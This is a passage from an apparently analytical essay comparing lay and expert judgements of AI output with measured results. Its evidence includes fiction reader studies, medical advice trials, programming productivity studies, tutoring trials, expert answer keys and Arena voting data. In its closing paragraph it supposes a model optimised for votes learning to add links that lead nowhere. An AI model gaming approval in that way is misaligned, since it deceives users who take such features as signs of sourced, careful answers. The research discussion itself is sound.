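| Writing quality, AI with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Style, AI with instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

When the AI had only instructions, trained readers preferred the human writers on writing quality, and general readers preferred the AI. With fine-tuned AI, both groups chose the AI more often, general readers by a larger margin. The models are from 2024, so these preference rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the reversal between reader groups shows that a ranking can depend on which readers an evaluator recruits.

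The general readers' preference wasn't simply noise, though as individuals they hardly agreed with each other. When the AI had only instructions, their kappa for quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. But each of these pairs was judged by 19 general readers and only three trained readers. The formula for the reliability of averaged ratings gives roughly 0.62 for the general panel and 0.68 for the trained one, so the two would be about equally reliable. A large panel can therefore show what general readers tend to like, even though a single reader's vote on a passage is almost worthless as a measurement.

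The trained readers may have seen faults that general readers missed. They tended to reject passages that AI-detection software identified as machine-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers didn't reject such passages. After fine-tuning, the software identified only 3% of the AI passages, and the trained readers' objection largely disappeared.

It can be hard to tell whether a cliché is an error or a matter of taste. A phrase seems worn out only to people who have read it many times, as teachers of creative writing have with most clichés. General readers might come to dislike the same phrases after reading a hundred AI stories. Researchers could test this by having general readers read many AI passages containing these phrases before judging. The gap between them and trained readers would mainly reflect experience if their choices moved towards those of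 the trained readers, but would be better called a difference in taste if they still liked the AI passages.

Trained readers may also have recognised the AI passages and marked them down for that reason. Porter and Machery's participants, who weren't told who wrote each poem, rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than poems they attributed to AI. The fiction study could have tested this by asking readers to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each passage. Loyalty to fellow writers can't be the whole explanation, since the trained readers preferred the fine-tuned AI's passages to those by their colleagues.

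Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that lay and expert readers want different things from a story. They combined five collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of topics and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two stories that reader preferred, and recorded which features the program relied on.

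The readers fell into two groups. Readability and sentence structure best predicted the choices of one group, mostly lay readers. The range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and the emotional tone best predicted the choices of the other, mostly critics and professional writers. The split is more convincing because the program had no information about anyone's training.

However, the lay readers and the critics judged different stories. One set of lay readers compared stories by a small AI model with stories by average writers, while some critics compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*. If AI and human stories differ mainly in sentence length in one collection and mainly in emotional tone in another, the program will pick out different features even for readers with identical tastes. Differences in taste could explain the result, but both groups would need to judge the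 same stories to confirm it.

### Medicine

Medicine probably offers the clearest examples of lay judges missing errors, because patients usually can't check a dose or a diagnosis. A proper comparison would show patients and physicians the same answers and ask both groups whether the advice is safe and, separately, whether it is clear and considerate.

Draft messages to patients show what else physicians might notice. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared models' draft replies with clinicians' replies. In one test, four clinicians wrote what they considered ideal replies to 300 messages from patients at an American hospital. An automated judge, which the researchers had checked against expert annotators, then matched the content of the drafts to those replies.

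Three small models first drafted replies with little guidance. On average, their drafts contained 26% of what the clinicians had written, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. But the drafts covered 74% of the clinicians' broad themes, such as medical assessment or planning. The models were particularly weak at asking patients for more information.

Patients can easily overlook a question that a model should have asked. Suppose someone writes that their back hurts, and a model replies with a page of sensible exercises. The patient may be pleased, but a clinician would first want to know whether the pain has spread to the legs. The reply would probably score well in an evaluation based only on patient satisfaction.

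But a difference from one clinician's reply isn't necessarily an error, because clinicians vary in how much they explain and how warmly they write. Seegmiller and colleagues recommend adapting models to each clinician's preferences. Physicians should therefore score errors and style separately, as with the pathologists' ratings.

### When the lay reader is the right judge

Most people who ask models for help are not experts in the topic. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) studied 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo estimated each user's knowledge of the topic from what they wrote, and classed 63.9% of users as novices and only 6.8% as proficient or expert. A panel of specialists would therefore represent users poorly, even if it judged accuracy very well.

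Ordinary readers are the right judges of a text that is meant for them and whose quality depends on how they respond. They know better than a specialist which sentence confused them, whether a joke was funny and whether advice sounded cold. If they enjoy a popular romance, an expert's dislike of it doesn't show that they were wrong. Chakrabarty and colleagues regard their general readers as closer than their trained readers to the public that buys books. But a literary magazine would learn more from the trained readers, who resemble its editors and probably its subscribers.

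Many texts need both expert and lay judges. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) recommends this for very short stories, with experts assessing form and originality and general readers assessing accessibility and emotional effect. For practical advice, experts are best used first, to remove answers with serious errors. Lay readers can then choose among the rest by clarity and tone without rewarding a dangerous answer. If the two groups' scores were averaged instead, an answer that gave the wrong dose of a medicine could still score well because it was easy to read.

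A lay reader's satisfaction can be a misleading measure even of clarity. In the Copilot conversations, estimated satisfaction was generally higher when the model answered at a proficient or expert level, whatever the user's own level, but novices wrote more when the answers were closer to their own level. Both findings are correlations, and a language model estimated the satisfaction scores, but the findings raise the possibility that people like expert-sounding answers they only partly understand. An evaluator can check whether readers understood the warfarin answers by asking what they would now give their father for his headache.

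## Comparisons of human preference with correctness and results

One way to check a judgement against a result is to ask readers what they would now give their father. When a criterion doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, researchers can test whether people choose the correct answers and whether the tools they favour help them. The two findings can differ. For example, a programmer might always prefer the correct code when comparing two samples, but work more slowly with the assistant that wrote it because there is so much to read.

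A good comparison measures preferences and results for the same models and assigns people to tools at random, because people who choose a tool may differ from those who don't. Testing a ranking also requires several models. Many studies compare one AI tool with no tool, which can show whether people notice that a tool helps them, but not whether they know which of two tools helps more.

### Programming

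*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured both preference and performance for 243 programmers, most of them students. They had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could, and a task counted as complete if the code passed hidden tests. Some worked without AI, while the others had a model that either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The study's design is still useful, although the models are now obsolete.

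| Model | Average time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Programmers liked CodeLlama-34b least, but those who used it finished tasks about a minute faster than those without AI, who took 400 seconds on average. They complained that its suggestions ignored the rest of their code. Its chat replies also took about 10 seconds, twice as long as the other two models' replies. Programmers rated chat more helpful than suggestions, but they performed similarly with both.

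Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences did not match productivity. This is a strong conclusion to draw from so few models, especially since GPT-3.5 ranked first for both in their results. Each condition had only about 25 to 40 people, and chance could explain both the time saved with CodeLlama-34b (p = 0.12) and its lower acceptance rate compared with CodeLlama-7b (p = 0.19).

The researchers also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 remained more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which is consistent with the time savings. Programmers presumably know more about a suggestion after working with it for a minute than when they accept it, so an evaluator might learn more by asking for a preference later.

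METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured how AI affected experienced developers' speed in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from their own work, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, they expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

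These developers could judge reasonably well how long a task would take. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they used AI, and 0.59 when they didn't. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which is hard to observe because a developer does each task only once, whereas a judge comparing two answers can at least see both.

Some developers said that work took less effort with AI. They could therefore have had a good reason to like the tools while being wrong about how the tools affected their speed, and a single rating of "helpfulness" would not separate effort from speed. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalising from these developers, who knew their large, mature projects extremely well, because AI may have helped them less than it would help a newcomer.

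METR's earlier finding of a slowdown is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include no effect.

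METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this selection problem worse. METR is redesigning the study and still treats developers' own reports of very large gains with caution.

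The update therefore removes the evidence that AI slows such developers down, but the earlier gap between what developers believed and what was measured remains a finding about early 2025. Turning down paid work is a stronger sign of preference than a click on a voting site. It suggests that developers value the tools a great deal, though not necessarily for the time they save.

### Health decisions

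A person who asks for medical advice has to describe the problem and decide what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) included both steps in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations and asked which conditions might be involved and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action in each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

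Participants used either an assigned model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and the right action less than 44.2% of the time. Those without an assigned model named the right action about as often as those with one, and a relevant condition significantly more often.

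Users never gave the models some of the information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their answers. On average, 34.0% of the conditions that the models suggested were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those in users' final lists. Users were therefore little better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

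These figures describe decisions, so we can't infer from them which model the participants would have voted for. But they suggest that the problem in the back-pain example may be common. Users leave out details, and a judge who sees only the finished answer may not notice that the model should have asked for them.

Medical exam questions did not reveal the problem either. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions while its users were right less than 20% of the time. Patients simulated by a language model did better than real people, and the two groups' results were only weakly correlated. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and people who are really ill might describe theirs more fully.

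### Learning

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) used exam results and student satisfaction to evaluate AI teaching aids that lecturers designed for their own classes, such as tutors that ask questions instead of giving answers. The trial covered 7,200 students, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would get the aids immediately and which would get them a term later.

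The aids raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Course evaluations didn't detectably change (estimate −0.11, interval −0.31 to 0.10), so a university that relied on them would have missed the improvement in exam scores.

Students seem to have liked the aids themselves. In a separate survey, those who said the aids had improved the course outnumbered those who said the opposite by 16 to 1. Course evaluations also reflect the lecturer, the workload and much else, so they may be too broad to detect one improvement. But only 2,019 of 4,898 students answered the survey, and people who think a tool helped them can be mistaken, as the developers in METR's study were.

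*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a ranking because it compared 13 AI tutors. The study, by the company Handshake AI, included 2,383 people. They took a practice test for the GRE, a US graduate school entrance exam, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and took a second test. Scores rose about six percentage points more with AI tutors than with the videos, and the gains from AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent. Separately, 51 expert tutors compared models' lesson plans and practice problems two at a time.

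The experts' preferences clearly separated the models, but some models that ranked low for teaching produced learning gains similar to those from human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed is part of the reason. Typical reply times ranged from 1.9 to 31 seconds, a wait that experts don't experience when they read a lesson plan. In the mathematics sessions, students who got faster replies wrote more messages, solved more practice problems and learned more. However, this is only a correlation, and it didn't appear in the verbal sessions.

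Measurement error may also hide a link between the experts' rankings and learning. Individual gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points, and each AI tutor had roughly 160 sessions, so each tutor's average gain is uncertain by about 2.5 points in either direction. That is large compared with an overall benefit of six points. Students did dispute fewer answers from the models whose practice problems the experts preferred, with a rank correlation of 0.71 in mathematics. The students could be wrong, but this suggests that the experts noticed mistakes in the materials.

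Human approval and measured results can also agree. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) tested an AI mathematics tutor with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors praised its questions, and some said they had learned new teaching methods from it. Pupils who used it solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. The trial was small and tested one AI system, so it can't show that the most popular of several tutors would teach best.

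### Agreement between preferences and standard benchmarks

The strongest case for a link between preference and correctness comes from comparing whole models. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) had 2,104 people compare conversations with four sizes of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, to conversations with GPT-3.5. The paper correlates these preferences with the models' scores on 160 standard benchmarks, most of which have answer keys.

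Most of the correlations between human preferences and benchmark scores were strong and positive, but they tended to be negative for questions about safety and for prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful answers. The researchers suggest that more capable models may be easier to mislead, or that the safety tests may be poor.

The study covered only four models, and two unrelated rankings of four models match exactly one time in 24. It compared 160 benchmarks with 55 sets of human scores, which makes 8,800 pairs, so chance alone would produce about 370 exact matches. The models also differed mainly in size, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. People may therefore rank models correctly when the gaps are large, and still be swayed by tone or length when two models are close.

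Benchmark scores are also imperfect predictors of results. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, users of higher-scoring models worked faster, but the size of the gap in scores was a poor guide to the time saved. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on a standard coding benchmark than the chat version of CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

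### Faults that automatic tests miss

Human judges sometimes catch errors that the criterion misses. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, counts a problem as solved if the model's code passes a set of tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

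To make this allowance, METR mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models' scores were about 24 points lower than on the automatic tests.

Some of the rejected code had errors that the tests missed: it broke another part of the project or didn't fix the original problem. Other changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers' judgement partly defines quality in these cases, since they have to maintain the code. The 68% figure shows how much their standards can vary, even for code that a project once accepted.

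METR doesn't present the result as a fixed limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write tidier code.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write them to check one particular solution, so a different but valid solution may fail. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at some failed changes for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one. Running the code and asking a maintainer are therefore complementary. If an evaluator can do only one, the choice between them depends on whether "good" means that the code works or that it is worth keeping.

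### When the experts are wrong

Expert judgement becomes a weaker check as models approach or overtake the experts. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems and their answers from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The researchers asked for numerical answers that would be hard to guess, to avoid disputes over equivalent formulas.

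GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 49 of the 50 problems. Its score was lower at first because several of its answers didn't match the experts'. When the experts checked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each of those cases.

An expert answer key can be adequate for grading a weak model but not a strong one, because the key's errors account for a larger share of its disagreements with the strong model. Suppose the experts are right 95% of the time, a model is right 98% of the time, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. The model is right and the experts are wrong on 4.9% of problems, the reverse is true on 1.9%, and both are wrong on 0.1%. When they disagree, the model is therefore right about 71% of the time. For a model that is right only 54% of the time, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was, the same calculation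 gives about 6%.

Evaluators can check both answers when a model and an expert disagree. The physicists could recognise their mistakes once they had a reason to look for them, so people may remain useful for checking work they would have got wrong themselves. However, this can't uncover a mistake that the model and the expert share, because nobody has a reason to look again.

Grading only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. *PHYRD* (2026), a paper on another physics benchmark, warns that numerical agreement doesn't establish that an analytical argument is valid. A model could reach the right number through two errors that cancel, and a grader who compares only the numbers would give it full marks.

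### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics, proofs can be checked without relying on a human grader to notice gaps. Mathematicians or models can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which each step has to follow from the axioms or from something already proved, and a computer program then checks every step. Chandra and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which came with a formal proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim they meant to prove, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

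A proof checker can't show whether a proof is worth reading. A valid thousand-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even would pass, but mathematicians would still judge it pointless and needlessly long. They may value a proof for explaining why a result is true, or for a method they can use elsewhere.

Chandra and colleagues describe a similar gap in physics. Physicists share some sense of which problems are interesting, though they are far from a consensus. When the researchers asked AI agents for new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a human might find dull. This is an impression from experience, which the researchers say they can't quantify. A sensible test would be to have physicists compare pairs of problems without knowing who or what wrote them, because the aim would be to measure the physicists' interest rather than the correctness of a calculation.

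### How soon and how cheaply a judgement can be checked

Grouping tasks by whether their results can be checked is often more useful than grouping them by domain. The table starts with tasks whose results are quick and easy to check.

| Task | Possible check | Time or cost | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof-checking program | Little human time once the formal proof exists | Interest and clarity |
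| Short program | Automatic tests | Usually seconds or minutes | Readability and untested cases |
| Physics calculation | An expert's answer | Up to about a day of expert work per problem | The reasoning, and the importance of the problem |
| Tutoring | Tests before and after | From an hour to a term | How long the learning lasts |
| Programming assistant | Timed trial on real work | Months, and developers willing to work without AI | Effort and enjoyment |
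| Medical advice | Doctors' agreed answers, then patients' health | Several doctors per case, then days to years | Clarity and kindness |
| Advice about a relationship | What happens afterwards | Months or years, if anyone finds out | What counts as a good outcome |
| Poetry and fiction | Readers' responses | As long as it takes to read | Whose responses should count |

For tasks in the first few rows, evaluators have little reason to ask people which answer is correct. They can run the check, then ask suitable judges about anything it doesn't settle, as METR did with its maintainers.

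Tutoring and programming assistants are too expensive to test in a full trial every time a new model comes out, but an occasional trial could show whether preferences predict results for that kind of task. If they do, evaluators could rely on preferences until the models or their users change, then repeat the trial. METR's experience suggests running the trial before people become unwilling to give up the tool.

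When a careful reader prefers one poem or story to another, no later result can prove that preference wrong. Advice is harder to judge by preference, because its outcome matters but usually comes long after the vote. Someone asking about ibuprofen for their father can vote for the more reassuring answer a minute after reading it. If he starts bleeding the following week, the vote will still count in favour of the model that gave that answer.

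## What users reward when they vote on deployed models

Arena collects votes of this kind, which users cast soon after reading. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

Visitors to Arena type their own prompts. The site picks two models at random to answer each prompt and hides their names until after the vote, so that reputation doesn't influence it. Visitors can choose one answer, call a tie or reject both as bad. Arena ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes.

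In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, up from about 3 million votes in April 2025. These figures imply that at most about one conversation in eight led to a vote. The company also sells evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks, and its annualized revenue was $100 million.

Nobody knows much about the voters, who are anonymous, pay nothing and choose whether to vote, but their prompts are easier to study. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, had a language model sort about 124,000 English prompts by topic. It classed 38% as requests for information, 19% as writing, 16% as practical guidance, 13% as coding and 7% as mathematics. *Who Defines "Best"?* puts the share of prompts about software and AI at about 30%, probably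 because its categories also include general questions about those subjects. By either count, technical users strongly influence the ranking.

Some votes carry almost no information. The same analysis found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". The two replies were often nearly identical, yet users picked a winner 79% of the time. These votes look like the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues found in ratings of greetings.

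### Accuracy, length and style

Fradkin and colleagues analysed 128,317 votes that Arena collected on English prompts from June to August 2024 and from April to July 2025. The votes covered 105 models. To measure accuracy, the researchers had another language model, GLM 5.2, score every answer from 0 to 10. A 10 meant every checkable claim was correct, a 6 or 7 allowed a minor error, and a 0 or 1 meant the answer was fundamentally wrong. They also recorded each answer's length, formatting, readability and tone.

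They then fitted a choice model, which is a statistical description of how people pick between options. It gives each answer a value *V* for a particular user:

*V* = style + model − *w* × *L*(*s*).

Here "style" adds up how much the user likes the answer's length, tables and so on, and "model" is a constant for each language model, covering anything else people like about it. *L*(*s*) is what an answer loses by having an accuracy score of *s* instead of 10. The weight *w* is how much this user cares about accuracy, and it averages 1. A user who doesn't reject both answers picks A with probability

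1 / (1 + e^(−(*V*(A) − *V*(B)))).

For example, *L*(7) was 0.29, so a perfect answer beats an otherwise identical one scored 7 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.29)), or 57%. The table applies the same formula to other estimates, for a user with average tastes and an average prompt.

| Two answers that are otherwise identical | How often the first one wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 10 against 9 | 53% |
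| Accuracy score of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy score of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy score of 10 against 3 | 79% |
| One standard deviation longer against shorter | 60% |
| With a table against without | 54% |
| With emoji against without | 52% |
| Assertive wording against none | 49% |

Accuracy mattered more than anything else the researchers measured, but mainly because users rejected very bad answers. They hardly distinguished a perfect answer from one with a small mistake. Assertive wording had a slightly negative effect, so the confident tone that misled crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* didn't generally win votes on Arena.

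Judging by the spread of lengths in the sample, an answer one standard deviation longer has roughly three times as many words. The extra length adds 0.39 to the answer's value, while a minor error, which lowers its score from 10 to 7, takes away 0.29. The estimates therefore imply that a long answer with a minor error would narrowly beat a perfect answer a third of its length.

Serious errors are harder to offset with length. Suppose GLM 5.2 gave Model A's advice about warfarin a 10 and Model B's a 3, and Model B's answer was ten times as long (about two standard deviations longer). Model A would still win 63% of the votes from users with average tastes. However, this average covers both errors that users noticed and errors they missed. Users who have never heard of the bleeding risk have no reason to mark Model B down, and most of them would vote for its answer because it is longer.

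Longer responses may also win votes because they contain fuller explanations and more examples, which Fradkin and colleagues did not measure separately. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, responses that were longer only because of padding mostly lost.

The type of prompt also changed what users rewarded. The researchers gave each prompt three scores, which summarised the features of prompts that best predicted how winning answers differed from losing ones. The first score was highest for prompts where long answers with lists, tables and bold text tended to win. For prompts one standard deviation higher on this score, the penalty for inaccuracy was 42% smaller, and a perfect answer beat one scored 7 only 54% of the time. This could be harmless if such prompts mostly ask for ideas or plans, where a small error matters little, but it would be more worrying if many were medical or legal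 questions.

Mathematics allows a more direct check because its answers are right or wrong. *Who Defines "Best"?* used two language models to grade answers to Arena's mathematical prompts and kept 2,143 pairs on which the models agreed. In 23% of these pairs, only one answer was correct, and users chose it 74% of the time. The remaining 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer. Users typically made mistakes on problems with complicated formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts and taxes.

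Both answers were correct in 67% of the mathematics pairs, and users still picked a winner in 56% of those. The winning answers were split about evenly between concise and elaborate. A mathematics ranking based on these votes therefore mixes correctness with users' tastes in explanation.

### How much users differ

Fradkin and colleagues also estimated how tastes vary between users. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% of users prefer one without, and 46% dislike emoji. Only 9% prefer shorter answers. An estimated 16% of users give accuracy no weight.

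The researchers used these estimates to simulate 1,000 users and ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best choice on average, but 53% of the simulated users would have been better off with another model. They also imagined a personalized service that generates all ten answers and shows each user the one that best fits their tastes. Its answers would beat Gemini's 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a service that assumes everyone has average tastes. The personalized service chose models with lower average benchmark scores than Gemini. No real users voted on these choices, but the results suggest that a single ranking could recommend the wrong model to about half of Arena's users.

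The 16% figure is much less certain than it looks. Arena's data have one vote per prompt, and the researchers treated every vote as if it came from a different person. They inferred the spread of tastes from patterns across votes, so they can't distinguish people who never care about accuracy from people who care about it only in some conversations. The data would also fit the claim that about a sixth of votes, rather than a sixth of people, ignore accuracy.

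The estimate also depends on assumptions about how users' tastes vary. The researchers assumed that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. With that assumption removed, the choice model fitted the votes equally well, and 10% of users in it mildly preferred answers that GLM 5.2 had scored as less accurate. A version with three types of user fitted better still. In it, 35% of users gave accuracy almost no weight, 48% gave it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% gave it more than five times the average. That 17% accounts for about nine-tenths of the total weight on accuracy. They may be the users who are able to check answers, or just the ones who choose to.

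### Problems with measuring accuracy

If GLM 5.2 wrongly marks down a correct answer, a user who votes for that answer will seem to be ignoring accuracy. Random mistakes in GLM 5.2's grading therefore make users seem to care less about accuracy than they do.

To see how common such mistakes might be, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample. They grouped the scores as low (0 to 3), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), and the two models chose the same group for 81% of answers (kappa of 0.60). The models usually agreed on high scores, but Claude gave middle scores to only 46% of the answers that the first model had placed in the middle group. They disagreed most often about very long prompts and answers. The comparison can't reveal any errors that both models missed.

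"Accuracy" also means different things for different prompts. GLM 5.2 scored a poem's accuracy by whether it was internally consistent and followed the instructions. A user who prefers a moving poem that ignores the requested rhyme scheme would count as choosing style over accuracy.

Even without the choice model, the link between accuracy and votes is modest. When the two answers had different scores, the higher-scored one won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. When they were in different groups, the one in the higher group won 64% of the time.

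All the models in the data date from 2025 or earlier, and Fradkin and colleagues accept that the latest ones are much better. If tastes have stayed the same, style probably decides more votes now, because two strong models will often both deserve a 9 or a 10, and the difference between those scores changes the result by only three percentage points.

### The reasons behind votes in different topics

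A vote doesn't include the voter's reason, so it doesn't show whether an answer with headings won because it was clear or because it looked professional. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou tried to infer voters' reasons from an early Chatbot Arena dataset of 33,000 conversations in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025). They kept 18,319 English conversations with a single exchange and a clear winner. They showed GPT-4o each pair of answers, told it which had won, and asked it to list preferences that could explain the choice.

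GPT-4o produced 4,469 differently worded preferences. The researchers had it group similar ones into 230 categories, then kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of conversations, which covered more than 89% of the original preferences. Clarity was the most common, appearing in 48% of conversations, followed by thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

Vodrahalli and colleagues also identified the preferences that were most distinctive of each topic.

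| Topic | Share of conversations | Most distinctive preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technology | 27% | Clarity, accuracy |
| Arts and humanities | 17% | Humour, innovation |
| Computer science and AI | 10% | Clarity, direction (such as step-by-step instructions) |
| Social sciences | 5% | Customisation, diversity |
| Health | 4% | Direction, helpfulness |

This pattern supports premise 3, that people adapt their criteria to the task. Humour rarely appeared among the reasons in computer science, and clarity and accuracy were less common than average in the arts. The health row is less encouraging because accuracy isn't among its distinctive preferences. Users may have cared about accuracy but been unable to judge it, or the answers may have been about equally accurate.

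However, GPT-4o wrote these explanations, not the voters. A language model could produce much the same pattern from the general view that humour is welcome in a story and unhelpful in code, without detecting anything about the voters. One could test this by telling GPT-4o that the losing answer had won. If it gave equally plausible reasons for the false result, its explanations would be weak evidence about the real one.

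To check the explanations, 50 people saw pairs of answers, learned which had won, and selected likely reasons from a list. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. But the other options came from different conversations, so many of them wouldn't have fitted the answers. The raters were also guessing why strangers had voted, so their responses show that GPT-4o's reasons were plausible but don't establish that they were correct.

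The 89% figure is the share of GPT-4o's differently worded preferences that fell into the 21 categories. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe it as the share of variation across individuals that the categories capture, but they had no information about individuals.

Users seem to have no comparable criterion for political questions. *Who Defines "Best"?* found 81 votes with a winner in which at least one answer took a side on a disputed political or historical question. The answers that took a side won 54% of the time, which is close enough to half to be chance. One user may reward an answer for taking the same side that leads another user to reject it, so the winner depends on who votes.

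### Votes on data science reports

Asking voters why they chose as they did gives better evidence about their reasons. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting site for AI agents that analyse data. Users upload their own data and a question, and two agents each write code, run it and produce a report, typically with charts and tables. The user then votes without knowing which model ran which agent. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

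Users could tick reasons for their choice, and did so for 1,751 votes. They chose "more complete" in 61% of these, "more accurate" in 48%, "better charts" in 32% and "faster" in 11%. Claude Opus 5 came first overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol came first among the votes that cited accuracy.

Sun and colleagues compared these reasons with measurable features of the reports. They controlled for which models were competing and for nine features at once, including the number of words and pages. One standard deviation more figures raised the odds of winning by 68%. The same increase in running time raised them by 59%, and in the number of tables by 58%. Extra words had no detectable effect.

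Charts and tables can make results easier to understand, and a longer run may allow more checks. Users might also take these features as signs of careful work without reading the analysis closely. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations. An experiment could add redundant charts to half of the reports and test whether those reports won more votes.

Three LLM judges also voted on 500 of the pairs, and each agreed with the human vote about two-thirds of the time. The humans chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for the LLM judges. In 37 pairs, the LLM judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. They voted for the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, while the humans did so in 15 pairs (41%).

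No independent expert decided which reports in the 37 pairs were more correct, so the result is less damning than it sounds. The LLM judges were voting for reports they had themselves called more correct, so their high scores aren't surprising. Fifteen out of 37 is also compatible with humans choosing at random. And the users had brought their own questions, so they may have known that a statistical refinement the judges admired made no difference to their decision.

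Ordinary users may be poor judges of the statistics. In one survival analysis, which studies how long it takes for an event to happen, the user preferred a report with stronger charts, but all three LLM judges chose the other report. Two of them noted that it properly handled cases in which the event had not yet happened, and that it didn't treat a lack of evidence for a difference as proof that there was no difference. A user who doesn't know these methods could easily overlook both points.

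### When developers aim for approval

So far, users have voted on models that developers built for many purposes. If developers build a model to win votes, a feature that used to indicate a good answer may no longer do so. For example, users have good reason to like links, because an answer with links usually has sources, but a model can learn to add links that lead nowhere.

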